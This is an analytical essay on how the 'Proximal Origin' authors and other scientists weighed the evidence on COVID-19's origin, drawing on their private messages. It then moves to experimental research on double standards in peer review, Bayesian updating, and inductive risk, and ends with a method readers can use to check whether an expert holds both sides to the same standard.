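The published sentence about "any type of laboratory-based scenario" covers infection from a wild sample. Three weeks earlier, Rambaut had pointed out that their evidence could not address that possibility. A bat virus's genome looks the same whether the virus infects a villager or the researcher who collected it, so the genome gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two explanations. Andersen agreed that they could not rule it out. No discovery between late February and 17 March changed this.

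The paper's argument against laboratory culture has a similar problem. The paper said that growing SARS-CoV-2 in a laboratory would have required a very similar starting virus, and that nobody had described one. Fouchier had made this argument in comments on a draft of 8 February. In private, Holmes called his comments "crap", Andersen said it would be "very foolhardy" to rule out a laboratory on those grounds, and Rambaut said Fouchier was treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. All three knew that the Wuhan institute had many unpublished viruses in its freezers. RmYN02 and the pangolin viruses made a natural origin more probable, but they had no bearing on what was in those freezers. Holmes, Andersen and Rambaut therefore published an argument they had thought bad, though they had learned nothing that made it better.

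"The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" also argued that an engineer would have made the virus bind to human cells in the way computer models predicted to be best, which SARS-CoV-2 does not do. The argument relied on research by Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, who gave Sen. Rand Paul's staff an interview in April 2026. According to a summary by Paul's office (2026), Baric had found years earlier that a virus that binds too tightly spreads less well, so a knowledgeable engineer might avoid the supposedly ideal binding. The summary comes from the authors' chief critic, but if it is accurate, the argument was weaker than the paper suggested. That would be an honest error unless the authors knew of Baric's experiment.

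Defenders of the paper on the forum stress that "implausible" does not mean "impossible". The paper said it was currently impossible to prove or disprove the theories other than deliberate manipulation. This is a fair answer to politicians who claim that the paper had ruled out a leak, but it is less convincing as a defence of the wording, because Andersen himself later summarised the paper as saying "there's no way".

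### The odds they gave in June 2020

The exchange that attracted most attention in 2026 took place on 11 June 2020, three months after publication. The file from Sen. Rand Paul's office shows Andersen telling the others that some "smoking(ish) guns" had begun to appear. He listed several worries:

- The furin site was exactly where researchers had once inserted one into the original SARS virus.
- A cow coronavirus had acquired a furin site while growing in cell culture.
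- SARS-CoV-2 tended to lose its site in culture, which suggested that the site was active there.
- The virus had changed less than he expected as it spread among people.

He also thought that some of the paper's arguments had failed. Engineering was evidently not so hard, since another laboratory had rebuilt SARS-CoV-2 from its genetic sequence in under two weeks. The paper had also described the risky culturing of bat viruses as common in laboratories all over the world, but he now believed that only the Wuhan institute did it. That mistake had favoured the paper's conclusion, because an outbreak near such a laboratory would be less of a coincidence if every country did this work. He wrote "I have less confidence in that statement at this stage" about the paper's claim that there was no way someone had inserted the site.

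Holmes disagreed. He saw "more evidence against lab escape than when we wrote the paper", and replied that furin sites are common in natural viruses and that coronaviruses often jump between species. He also thought the loss of the site in culture was evidence that it had not originated there. After a group video call, Andersen posted a line with a picture of a bat, then "Eddie: 80/20" and "Kristian: 70/30". Holmes soon changed his figure to 90/10.

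In *Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science*, Paul's Senate Homeland Security Committee reads these figures as the chance of a laboratory origin, with Andersen giving 30% and Holmes giving 20%, later 10%. This is probably right, but it is an inference from a bat emoji and the conversation before it. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. wrote in *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence* that four scientists had traded odds, but the messages contain figures from only two.

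The exchange does not show that Andersen disbelieved the paper when he published it. In the same conversation he wrote that he "still" believed the virus was natural, and that he had been "highly skewed towards 'natural'" when writing the paper. He was writing privately to people who had been there, so he had little reason to invent this. Pielke leaves this out when he concludes that the authors' beliefs had never matched the paper.

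We can roughly estimate from the conversation how Andersen weighed the evidence. He wrote that "given no data, I find both scenarios to be equally probable", so his prior odds were 1 to 1. If he ended at 70 to 30 for a natural origin, he thought the evidence as a whole favoured nature by a factor of about 2.3. If "highly skewed" had meant 95% for nature, or 19 to 1, the new findings had moved him towards a laboratory origin by a factor of about 8. The 95% is a guess, but someone who could not accept unwelcome evidence would be unlikely to move that far.

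Even so, a 30% chance is far from implausible. By June, the lead author no longer held the opinion stated in the paper, but governments and journalists were still relying on the paper.

Andersen also reported that most scientists he talked to, including people who did similar experiments, thought there was probably a connection to the laboratory. They were not a representative sample, and he may have misjudged their views. But if he was right, the public debate in early 2020 gave a misleading picture of private opinion, as in the earlier conference example.

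### The DEFUSE proposal

In September 2021 a leaked grant proposal called DEFUSE gave the authors a new reason for doubt. In 2018 the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had asked DARPA, the US defence research agency, to fund work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan institute and Baric. The proposal included plans to insert furin sites. DARPA rejected the proposal.

The responses of Holmes, Andersen and Rambaut look like normal science. Holmes wrote that there was still no evidence that the Wuhan laboratory had possessed SARS-CoV-2, but found it "very striking" that a bat-derived virus with a furin site had appeared in a city named in such a proposal. Andersen thought the matter should not be dismissed out of hand. He proposed comparing the sites mentioned in DEFUSE with the same sites in SARS-CoV-2 and its relatives, and said this was important "irrespective of what it's going to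 end up showing". Rambaut thought that if they found anything suspicious, they should say so.

Other remarks from that morning do not. Rambaut wrote that "We just need to re-convince ourselves it is coincidence", stating the conclusion before the analysis. He may have been expressing confidence about the outcome, since he and Andersen had just said they expected to find nothing. He then suggested that they stay off email or "carefully curate some emails for the FOI records", meaning the records that outsiders can obtain under freedom-of-information laws. Andersen replied "Exactly" and proposed investigating first and starting an email chain afterwards.

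Scientists who expect hostile readers may hide their analysis whether or not it is honest. But the exchange makes any emails they later wrote on the subject less useful as evidence. Readers should treat those emails as public statements, because the scientists had discussed writing them for an audience.

### What Andersen told Congress

In July 2023 Andersen testified to the House subcommittee that by the time the final paper appeared, he "no longer believed that a 'culturing' scenario was plausible". But on 16 April 2020, a month after publication, he wrote in a message that he was still not fully convinced that culturing had played no part. The two statements are compatible if he thought culturing was very unlikely but had not ruled it out, which would also fit his being "highly skewed" towards nature. They don't clearly show that he lied, though "still" suggests that his doubt had never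 gone away.

He also testified that the case for a natural origin "has only been further supported by additional evidence and studies". This was a defensible opinion about the literature published by 2023, but as an account of his own thinking it omitted the weeks in 2020 when additional evidence had moved him in the opposite direction. Pielke argues that the testimony failed to convey those doubts, and the messages support him on this point. Andersen made his 2021 and 2023 statements before the June 2020 and September 2021 messages were released, so the statements cannot be read as a response to their release.

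An opponent of the authors selected the new files. The first contains 13 pages from a numbered series that runs to at least 1,219. The evidence was also selective in 2023, when the House majority's report used cropped screenshots of conversations that The Intercept (2023) published more fully. Cropping matters because it can remove context that changes how a message reads. In a message of April 2020 that critics circulated, Holmes said that China was trying to "rewrite what happened", but he also said he was fairly certain that the Chinese government wanted to stop all discussion of the origin, rather than to hide a laboratory escape in particular.

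A similar charge against Fauci mostly fails. In a diary entry of 26 January 2020, Fauci wrote that Wuhan's Huanan seafood market was "not the source" of the virus but its "amplifier". Paul cited this as proof that Fauci had privately rejected the natural origin he defended in public. FactCheck.org points out that the entry goes on to say the virus had jumped from animals to humans somewhere. It also notes that Fauci called the market an amplifier in a newspaper interview three weeks later. The virologist Felicia Goodrum told NPR (2026) that Fauci may still have been less certain among colleagues than when reassuring a frightened public.

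### What the authors and their colleagues had at stake

The clearest evidence is of a desire not to feed conspiracy theories. On 23 May 2020 Holmes argued in private that the Global Virome Project, a plan to catalogue the world's unknown viruses, would require hundreds of thousands of risky experiments. He called this an unacceptable risk even if SARS-CoV-2 was natural, but did not know how to say so "without encouraging the lab escape crowd". Andersen replied, "that's why I haven't said anything". By their own account, they withheld a professional opinion about safety because it might have made an unwelcome hypothesis more popular.

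Relations with China influenced the wording they considered. On 2 February Rambaut warned of the uproar that would follow if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He proposed saying that they could not distinguish natural evolution from escape, and were therefore "content with ascribing it to natural processes". Andersen called this a reasonable conclusion, though he disliked mixing politics with science. Rambaut's conclusion does not follow, because if two explanations fit the evidence equally well, either could be true. The exchange shows that they weighed the consequences of a conclusion as well as its truth. It can't explain everything in the paper, because it took place six weeks before publication, when they had yet to see much of the evidence that later persuaded them.

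They are less likely to have written the paper to protect a colleague. Pielke quotes a message of 1 May 2020 in which Holmes said the paper "did him [Baric] a MASSIVE favour", because Baric would otherwise have been targeted. But Holmes was describing an effect the paper had after it appeared. The authors also did not like Baric much. Fox News reports that they suspected him of trying to undermine them, and in September 2021 Rambaut wanted a strategy to avoid being associated with him or with EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak.

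Their funding gave them a motive, but there is little evidence that it affected the paper. Fauci, Collins and Farrar together oversaw about $72 billion of research money that year, according to U.S. Right to Know, and Fauci's institute had helped fund research in Wuhan. In the summer of 2020 it awarded $82 million to a network that included Andersen, Garry and EcoHealth. However, Andersen testified that reviewers had scored his application in November 2019, before the virus was known. Holmes wrote of "pressure from on high", but the rest of his message was about how quickly the paper had come together.

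House Republicans alleged that the funders had "undue influence" on the paper, while Democrats found none (Gounder 2026, *Fact-check*). Andersen testified that the only suggested edit came from Farrar, who preferred "improbable" to "unlikely" in one place, and that all three funders had encouraged the group to examine the possibility of a laboratory origin. According to *Featured Files (2026)*, a list on Paul's own website, Fauci also told Andersen to report his concerns to the FBI and MI5, which someone trying to bury the question would have been unlikely to do. Gounder still thinks it fair to criticise Fauci for citing the paper at the White House without disclosing his part in its beginnings.

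Fouchier expressed the fear of regulation explicitly in his comments on the February draft. He wanted less attention to an accidental release partly because this would "limit the chance of new biosafety discussions" that might obstruct research. He was not an author, and the authors knew he had a stake in the question. Andersen called him "much too conflicted to think about this issue straight". Yet they used his argument without telling readers where it came from.

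Together, the messages are strong evidence that the authors adjusted what they said. They left out a possibility they could not exclude, stated their conclusion more firmly than their evidence allowed, and kept quiet about risks because they feared helping the other side. The evidence that loyalty distorted what they believed is much weaker. By March 2020 they seem to have sincerely thought a natural origin more likely, and Andersen, at least, was still willing to change his mind.

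### The statement in *The Lancet*

Another prominent dismissal of a laboratory origin appeared in *The Lancet* on 19 February 2020, in a statement by 27 scientists supporting their Chinese colleagues. The scientists wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin", and declared that they had no competing interests.

Daszak had drafted the *Lancet* statement. His organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so a laboratory leak could have ruined its reputation and funding. In emails that U.S. Right to Know obtained later in 2020, Daszak told Baric he wanted to avoid linking the statement to their collaboration so that it would look more independent. Baric agreed not to sign, because his signature would seem self-serving. Daszak signed anyway, along with at least four others who had positions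 at EcoHealth. In June 2021 *The Lancet* invited the signatories to reconsider their disclosures and published a much longer disclosure from Daszak.

Farrar and Drosten both signed the statement after taking part in the call of 1 February, and two more signatories worked for Farrar at the Wellcome Trust. The 27 signatories and the five scientists who wrote "Proximal Origin" therefore can't be counted as 32 experts who reached the same conclusion separately. The statement also offered no new analysis and relied on other people's genetic studies. The undisclosed interests behind it are good reason to give it very little weight, but they aren't evidence for a leak, since Daszak had the same motive to deny one whether or not it had happened.

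### The evidence for a market origin

Most of the published evidence about the virus itself points to the Huanan market. The earliest known patients lived near it, including those with no known link to it. Chinese researchers found traces of the virus in the market, mainly in areas that sold live mammals, and some of the positive samples also contained DNA from species that can catch the virus, such as raccoon dogs. Analyses of early viral genomes suggest that the virus jumped to people there twice. Infected animals would explain two jumps better than a single laboratory accident would, but the analysts corrected errors in their calculations, which considerably reduced the support for two jumps.

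Each finding has limits. Doctors in Wuhan first looked for patients with links to the market, so cases nearby were easier to find. The "Proximal Origin" authors discussed this detection bias among themselves in early 2020, before they helped to write leading papers in favour of the market. A sample that contains both viral RNA and raccoon dog DNA does not prove that a raccoon dog was infected, because a sick trader could have left the virus. Nobody has found an infected animal. Gounder reports that Chinese officials tested 457 specimens from 18 species at the market and all were negative, but these came from strays, pests and frozen goods. The live mammals had gone by 1 January 2020, before sampling began, so the failure to find an infected animal is weaker evidence against the market than it appears.

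### The evidence for a laboratory origin

The case for a laboratory origin begins with the outbreak's location in Wuhan, whose institute was a world centre for research on this family of bat viruses. The viruses' known natural hosts live more than a thousand kilometres away, in southern China and South-East Asia. The institute worked with some of these viruses at biosafety level 2, which involves fewer precautions than scientists normally take with dangerous airborne viruses. The furin site remains unusual among the virus's close relatives, and DEFUSE shows that the institute's partners had thought of adding one. The Chinese government has also withheld data.

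No one has shown that the institute had SARS-CoV-2 or a virus similar enough to become it. DARPA did not fund DEFUSE, and Baric told Paul's staff that he would have inserted the furin sites, which would have placed that work in North Carolina. The site also looks clumsy as a piece of engineering, because the insertion straddles two of the three-letter groups in which the genetic code is read instead of fitting between them. Andersen and Rambaut discussed how a laboratory could have produced this by accident or design, but neither thought it the obvious method. China's secrecy is ambiguous too, because an outbreak from a poorly regulated wildlife market would also have embarrassed its government.

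Much of the dispute is about which coincidence is harder to accept. If the virus was natural, it happened to emerge in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory. If it leaked from a laboratory, the first large cluster happened to appear at one of only four markets known to sell live wild mammals in a city of 11 million people.

### Where opinion stood in late 2026

In June 2025, the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported that the weight of the available evidence favoured a spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. The group also said it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory leak without information that China had not supplied, including hundreds of early viral sequences and records from Wuhan's laboratories. Fox News summarised the finding as a conclusion that the virus had spilled over from animals, which was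 more definite than what the group had reported.

American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of the virus. The FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA consider a laboratory origin most likely, the last two with low confidence, but disagree about which laboratory. Five others favour a natural origin or are undecided, according to FactCheck.org. The agencies' judgements are not fully independent of the scientists'. A CIA memorandum that Sen. Rand Paul's office (2026) released records that Fauci encouraged the agency to contact Andersen, Holmes and Garry, and notes that all three had argued for a natural origin. Germany's foreign intelligence service put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80–95% in 2020, as newspapers revealed in March 2025. The agencies have published little of their evidence, so outsiders cannot check how they weighed it.

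In the best survey of specialists, an early one published in 2024, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, questioned 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts from 47 countries. On average they gave a natural origin a probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. About one in five thought an unnatural origin at least as likely as a natural one. So most specialists favoured a natural origin but did not regard the alternative as absurd. The average for an accident lies between the 30% and the 10% at which Andersen and Holmes ended their exchange in June 2020.

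Since then the public argument has become fiercer, but little new evidence about the virus has appeared. In July 2026 the Associated Press reported that many scientists still favoured a natural origin and that no new scientific information supported a leak (*Dr. Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins*, ABC7 Los Angeles). Fauci declined to answer Paul's questions at a hearing that month, and the committee voted in August to hold him in contempt of Congress. Paul was still releasing pages of Fauci's diary in October. Nearly all of this material concerns what officials and scientists said or knew. The published evidence still favours a natural origin, probably at the market, but a laboratory accident remains a serious possibility.

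### The influenza of 1977

Virologists faced a similar question after an H1N1 influenza virus spread from northern China and the Soviet Union to much of the world in 1977. It mainly infected people under about 25. Older people had immunity because similar viruses had circulated until 1957, when H1N1 disappeared from the human population.

In 1978 Katsuhisa Nakajima, Ulrich Desselberger and Peter Palese found that the new virus's genetic material was almost identical to that of viruses from 1950. Influenza makes frequent copying errors, so a strain that had been infecting people or animals for 27 years should have accumulated many differences. The virus had apparently spent those years frozen. It might conceivably have survived in natural ice, but scientists' freezers were a much more obvious place.

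An article in the WHO's bulletin that year nevertheless excluded a laboratory source, on the grounds that the laboratories concerned had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. Like Fouchier's argument in 2020, this one relied on what laboratories were known to have.

Virologists now widely accept that human activity caused the epidemic, though they disagree about how. Palese wrote in 2004 that the virus was thought to have come from vaccine trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1, citing a private communication from a Chinese virologist. Shanta Zimmer and Donald Burke concluded in 2009 that an accidental laboratory release was probable. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015 and thought a vaccine trial or a deliberate exposure more likely than a simple laboratory accident.

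The precedent raises the prior for a research-related pandemic above zero, but we can learn little from it about how such a virus would arise in a coronavirus laboratory. In 1977 the genome was strong evidence of a research origin because it matched a strain that scientists were known to have kept. No one has found a stored virus that matches SARS-CoV-2 in the same way.

Palese signed the *Lancet* statement in 2020, and in 2021 he called for a thorough investigation of the virus's origin. Gronvall told FactCheck.org that there was "overwhelming scientific evidence" that COVID-19 came from a market. Both had accepted that people probably caused the 1977 epidemic, so neither can have been unwilling on principle to blame research. But accepting this carried little risk for them, because the epidemic was decades old when they wrote and no one was threatening to close laboratories over it.

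## Whether both sides face the same standard of proof

An expert can say the same thing in private as in public and still hold evidence she dislikes to a higher standard. Harsh criticism of an unwelcome study doesn't prove this, because the study may be bad. Researchers can test for a double standard by writing two descriptions of a study, with identical methods but opposite results, and randomly assigning reviewers to read one of them. If one group rates the methods clearly lower, the difference in results is probably the reason.

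### The same methods with opposite results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tried this on 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists often changed children's behaviour by rewarding it, and critics had argued that a child who wins prizes for a task loses interest once the prizes stop. The reviewers read about an invented experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. In one version the rewarded children did better than the others after the prizes stopped, and in another they did worse. Mahoney made the second version by swapping two lines on a graph. A third version left out the results.

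Of the 75 reviewers, 67 replied. These are their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| | Result behaviourists liked | Result they disliked | No result shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Mahoney had also accidentally left a mistake in the paper. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Three of the twelve reviewers who read the version with the welcome result pointed this out, compared with ten of the fourteen who read the version with the unwelcome one. A journal that relied on such reviewers would mostly catch errors in papers whose results the reviewers disliked.

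The groups were small, and the gap in the methods ratings only just reached statistical significance. The reviewers hardly agreed with one another about the methods, though they had expected to agree closely. More seriously, all of them came from the behaviourist side. Without a group of critics for comparison, Mahoney couldn't rule out that reviewers on either side would have found the second version less convincing.

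A general preference for positive findings can't explain the gap, since both versions reported a clear difference between the groups of children. That preference does exist, though. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals read about a clinical trial that had found either a benefit or no difference. Those who read the "no difference" version spotted more errors in it and gave the methods lower scores, although they had no obvious loyalty to defend. So experts who pick apart a null result aren't necessarily protecting anyone. The preference may be weaker than the early experiments suggest. An article in Discover reports that a later, preregistered experiment with dummy submissions found less bias than most earlier ones.

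Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) sent more and less liberal psychologists a short report comparing the mental health of student activists and other students. In half the copies, they swapped the two groups throughout the results and discussion. The more liberal psychologists thought the paper more publishable when the activists came out healthier. But the reviewers' politics made little difference to how they rated the paper on specific criteria of scientific quality. Mahoney's reviewers did mark down the methods, so asking reviewers about specific criteria does not always keep them fair.

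A more recent experiment comes from Norway, where 82% of social scientists support one of four left-of-centre parties, compared with 44% of voters, according to Finseraas's slides *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen*. In *Ideological biases in research evaluations*, Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022) asked Norwegian researchers to judge an invented trial of meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. Some read that the meetings had made people's attitudes more liberal, and others that they had made them less liberal. Those who read the less liberal conclusion rated the same design as poorer and less important. The researchers also judged an invented study of robots in elderly care, and its conclusion made no difference to their ratings.

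The robot study suggests that the bias depends on the subject, but it doesn't show that politics is the reason. The researchers may have had no firm expectations about robots. They probably expected the meetings to reduce prejudice, because a large body of research has found that contact between groups usually does. Anyone familiar with that research had a reason other than politics to be suspicious of the opposite result.

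### Parapsychologists and their critics

Jonathan Koehler's 1993 paper on prior beliefs and evidence quality reports two experiments. In the first, he gave 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences background information on invented scientific issues, which led them to form weak or strong beliefs. He then asked them to judge research reports. They thought better of the reports that agreed with their new beliefs, especially if they held those beliefs strongly. Because Koehler had made up the issues, nobody's career or friendships could depend on them, so belief alone was enough to produce the effect.

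Koehler's second experiment involved people with years invested in a dispute. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes how Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, and 131 scientists on the mailing lists of sceptics' organisations. Each received a description of an invented telepathy experiment of a common type called a ganzfeld study, in which one person tries to perceive what someone elsewhere is looking at. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the precautions, such as how well the experimenters had separated the two people. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied, rating the experiment on nine seven-point scales.

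Sceptics and parapsychologists both gave higher ratings to experiments whose results supported their own view, and the effect was larger among the sceptics. Kahan, in the Cultural Cognition Project post *Scientists & identity-protective cognition*, calls the sceptics' effect "substantially more dramatic", but Ersby reports that the difference between the camps was only marginally significant. Ersby's caution seems right, because the 39 sceptics were spread over four versions, with about ten for each.

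In both of Koehler's experiments, a study's result affected general judgements of its quality more than narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Abramowitz and colleagues had found much the same. When an expert tells a journalist that a study is "poorly designed", a good follow-up question is which part of the design is poor.

### When it is rational to doubt a surprising result

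The sceptics could have defended their ratings. If telepathy would overturn much of physics and biology, an experiment that seems to find it is more likely to contain a hidden mistake than one that doesn't.

Suppose that 80% of studies with a certain design are sound and the rest are flawed. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50%. Two readers agree on these figures, but before one such study, one reader gives the hypothesis a 5% chance of being true and the other gives it 95%.

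| | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hypothesis beforehand | 5% | 95% |
| Chance the study is sound, if it supports the hypothesis | 53% | 87% |
| Chance the study is sound, if it opposes the hypothesis | 87% | 53% |
| Probability of the hypothesis after a supporting study | 19% | 99% |

Both readers follow Bayes' rule exactly, and each trusts the methods more when the study comes out as expected, which is the pattern Koehler found. He concluded from his own Bayesian analysis that such ratings may be defensible, but he also gave reasons for scientists not to judge evidence this way. *Biases in the interpretation and use of research results* (1998), a review by Robert MacCoun, also accepts that biased interpretations are defensible under some conditions.

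The defence covers less than it seems to. The two readers disagree about whether the study is sound, but they give it the same likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.82}{0.18} \approx 4.6$$

The calculation already allows for the chance of a flaw. If the doubter lowers her opinion of the methods because of the result, and then gives the result less weight because of the methods, she counts her prior twice. She would use 53% instead of 80% in the formula, get a ratio of 2.5, and end up at about 11% instead of 19%. The difference is small for one study, but if she does this with every study, she becomes the grudging reader from the first section.

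It is also legitimate to give opposite results different weights when some flaws push results in one direction. For example, if the two people in a telepathy experiment can hear each other, they will score too many hits. In the example, if flawed studies always supported the hypothesis, the likelihood ratio of a supporting study would fall to about 3.3. This reasoning applies equally to believers and doubters, and a sceptic who relies on it can name the flaw and let others check for it.

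Koehler's data show that active participants in a scientific dispute judged a study's methods partly by its results. To tell whether they gave the results too much weight, we would need to know what each of them believed beforehand, how good their reasons were, and how often they thought such experiments went wrong. If the sceptics did react more strongly, they may have been more biased, or they may just have had a more extreme prior.

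It is also unclear how much of the effect came from loyalty. Kahan points out that most people read the second experiment as showing confirmation bias, because Koehler varied whether the result agreed with participants' beliefs, not what they stood to gain. But those beliefs also defined their camp, and many participants had spent years promoting its position. *Of preferences and priors* separated the effects of prior belief and loyalty among political partisans and found both. Nobody has done the same for scientists judging work in their own field.

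Prior beliefs don't fully explain why the general public judges some studies more harshly than others either. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* (Colombo, Bucher and Inbar, 2015), 101 people read short reports of invented studies, some of which supported offensive hypotheses, such as that men are more successful than women because they have greater mental abilities. Participants rated their agreement that each study was well conducted, averaging 3.36 out of 5 for offensive hypotheses and 3.76 for harmless ones. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how believable the hypotheses were, and in a second experiment, paying people to be accurate didn't remove it. The results show that people can penalise a study because its conclusion offends them, but the participants were online volunteers, so this doesn't establish that scientists do the same.

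A scientist who relies on a strong prior should therefore tell readers what it is. Williams complains in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi* that sceptics demand special standards for telepathy and similar claims without making clear what would meet them. The article appeared in the *Journal of Parapsychology*, whose readers have an interest in the answer, but the request is reasonable. A sceptic who gives telepathy odds of one in a million can say so. About nine independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.6, would then bring her to even odds, and she could explain why she doesn't regard the existing studies as independent.

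### When one kind of mistake does more harm

An expert can also ask for more evidence because of what would happen if she were wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

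The idea can be put in numbers. Let *A* be the harm of acting on the hypothesis when it is false, and *B* the harm of failing to act when it is true. Acting does less harm on average once the probability of the hypothesis exceeds

$$\frac{A}{A+B}$$

Suppose officials are considering whether to close a type of laboratory because one may have started an epidemic. If closing safe laboratories would do four times as much harm as leaving dangerous ones open, officials should close them only if the probability that they are dangerous exceeds 80%. Someone who starts at 10% would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 36 to reach that threshold. But extra inspections cost little, and failing to inspect a dangerous laboratory might do four times as much harm as inspecting a safe one. The threshold for inspections would then be 20%, and a likelihood ratio of just over 2 would be enough.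 An expert can therefore consistently oppose closure and support inspections on the same evidence.

She can't use the harm as evidence that the hypothesis is false. Colombo and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober that the ethical consequences of believing something give us no new information about how probable it is. Inductive risk can justify saying "we don't yet know enough to close laboratories", but not calling a laboratory accident implausible.

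Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people choose the threshold. That would be a good rule for expert commentary, though scientists can't always follow it in their research. Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that they have to make judgement calls long before they reach a probability. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, for instance, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous spots on slides of rat liver were tumours. Overcounting tumours could lead to needless regulation, and undercounting them could leave people exposed to a poison.

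An expert who wants a higher standard for this reason can state it openly. She might say, "I think there's a 40% chance that a laboratory started this epidemic. I'd want 80% before closing any laboratories, because they also make our vaccines, but only 20% for more inspections, so I support those now." Readers can then see whose harm she counted and disagree with her about it without guessing what she thinks of the evidence. If she mentions only the harm to virologists and not the harm of another epidemic, she is describing her own stake. She should also keep the same standard as new evidence comes in. If she asks for 80% this year and 95% once the probability approaches 80%, she probably never meant the first figure.

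### Psychologists who changed their minds

The swapped-result experiments show how scientists rate a single study, but the evidence on whether they learn from new results is more encouraging. In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) followed 1,096 psychologists while large teams repeated well-known experiments. Each psychologist read about up to three of the original findings and estimated the probability that each effect was more than trivially small. A year or more later, they read the new results and estimated the probabilities again. McDiarmid also used Bayes' rule to calculate, from each person's first estimates, what their second estimates would have been if they had accepted the new results at face value.

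| Average probability that the effect is more than trivial | When the new evidence should have lowered it | When the new evidence should have raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 63% | 68% |
| After | 28% | 80% |
| According to Bayes' rule | 5% | 97% |

The psychologists made about three-fifths of the warranted change when new evidence should have lowered their confidence, and about two-fifths when it should have raised it. This underreaction in both directions looks more like general caution than loyalty to established findings.

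Personal investment made little difference. Psychologists who had hoped that research would support a finding lowered their estimates *more* than others when it did not, mainly because they had started out more confident. Among those who started at the same level, each step up the five-point scale of investment left the final estimate about two points higher. In the journal version, published the same year, McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that investment discouraged people from changing their minds. Psychologists who considered themselves experts on bias did no better than the rest, while those who scored higher on intellectual humility did slightly better.

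McDiarmid also looked for the double standard that Mahoney had found. Some of the psychologists rated the plans for the new experiments before learning the results and again afterwards. Those who had believed in a finding did not become noticeably more critical of an experiment that counted against it.

Bayes' rule may have overstated how much the psychologists should have changed their minds, because the calculation treated each new experiment as an exact test of the original effect. A psychologist who thinks that a change of setting mattered should change their mind less. But even those who gave the new experiments top marks and saw only minor differences from the originals stopped at 17%, whereas the rule gave 4%. Some may also have guessed what the study was about and tried to look open-minded.

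The study was a fairly mild test of loyalty, because hoping that a finding is true is a much weaker motive than having a laboratory that depends on it. The new experiments were also unusually large and careful, which left little room for objections. The psychologists who rated the plans first had also committed themselves before they knew the results. Mahoney had suggested a similar safeguard for journals, in which referees would judge a study's methods without seeing its results. Readers can do the same by reading the methods section before the abstract.

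### Matching each objection

Readers can check whether a newspaper commentator holds both sides to the same standard, even though they can't run a swapped-result experiment on her. They can first list each of her objections to the unwelcome evidence in general terms, so that "their sample was tiny" becomes "small sample". They can then check whether the most important evidence for the view she prefers has the same fault. If it does, they can look at whether she said so, in that article or elsewhere, and whether she drew the same conclusion from it. Dismissing one study for a fault and only adding a brief caveat to the other is also a double standard.

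Suppose a new study reports that seal pups with tracking tags glued to them die more often than untagged pups. A biologist who has tagged seals for twenty years calls the study unconvincing and an older one, which found no difference, reassuring.

| Her objection to the new study | Does it apply to the older study? | Did she say so? | Same standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed only 60 pups | Yes, it followed 45 | No | No |
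| The researchers tagged the pups that were easiest to catch, which may have been the weakest | No, they drew lots | – | Yes |
| An animal rights charity paid for it | Yes, a tag manufacturer paid | Yes | Yes |
| It covered one colony in one harsh winter | No, it covered three colonies over four years | – | Yes |

Three of her four objections are fair, and the second might be enough to make the older study the better one. But she missed a serious objection to the older study, which is that it was too small. If tags raised the death rate from 20% to 30%, a study of 45 pups, half of them tagged, would detect the difference only about 12% of the time with the usual statistical test. The older study would therefore probably have found no difference even if tags were killing pups. She has good reasons to doubt the new study, but not to feel reassured by the old one. We can't tell from the table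 alone whether loyalty caused her oversight, but we can correct her conclusion without knowing that.

The procedure also works on the origin of COVID-19. "Proximal Origin" objected to laboratory culture because nobody had described a close enough starting virus, but nobody had found such a virus in an animal either. The paper acknowledged this and excused it because scientists have sampled only a small fraction of the coronaviruses in nature. That is a good excuse, but a laboratory origin has an equally good one, since the starting virus could have been among the unpublished viruses in the Wuhan institute's freezers. Many supporters of a laboratory leak make the opposite mistake, treating the failure to find an infected market animal as a serious problem while explaining the missing laboratory virus by saying that China is hiding its records.

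Even hostile critics can apply the same standard of proof to both sides. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Some of his critics attacked his statistics. They also made the same objection to many other studies in experimental psychology, their own field, where it was much less welcome.

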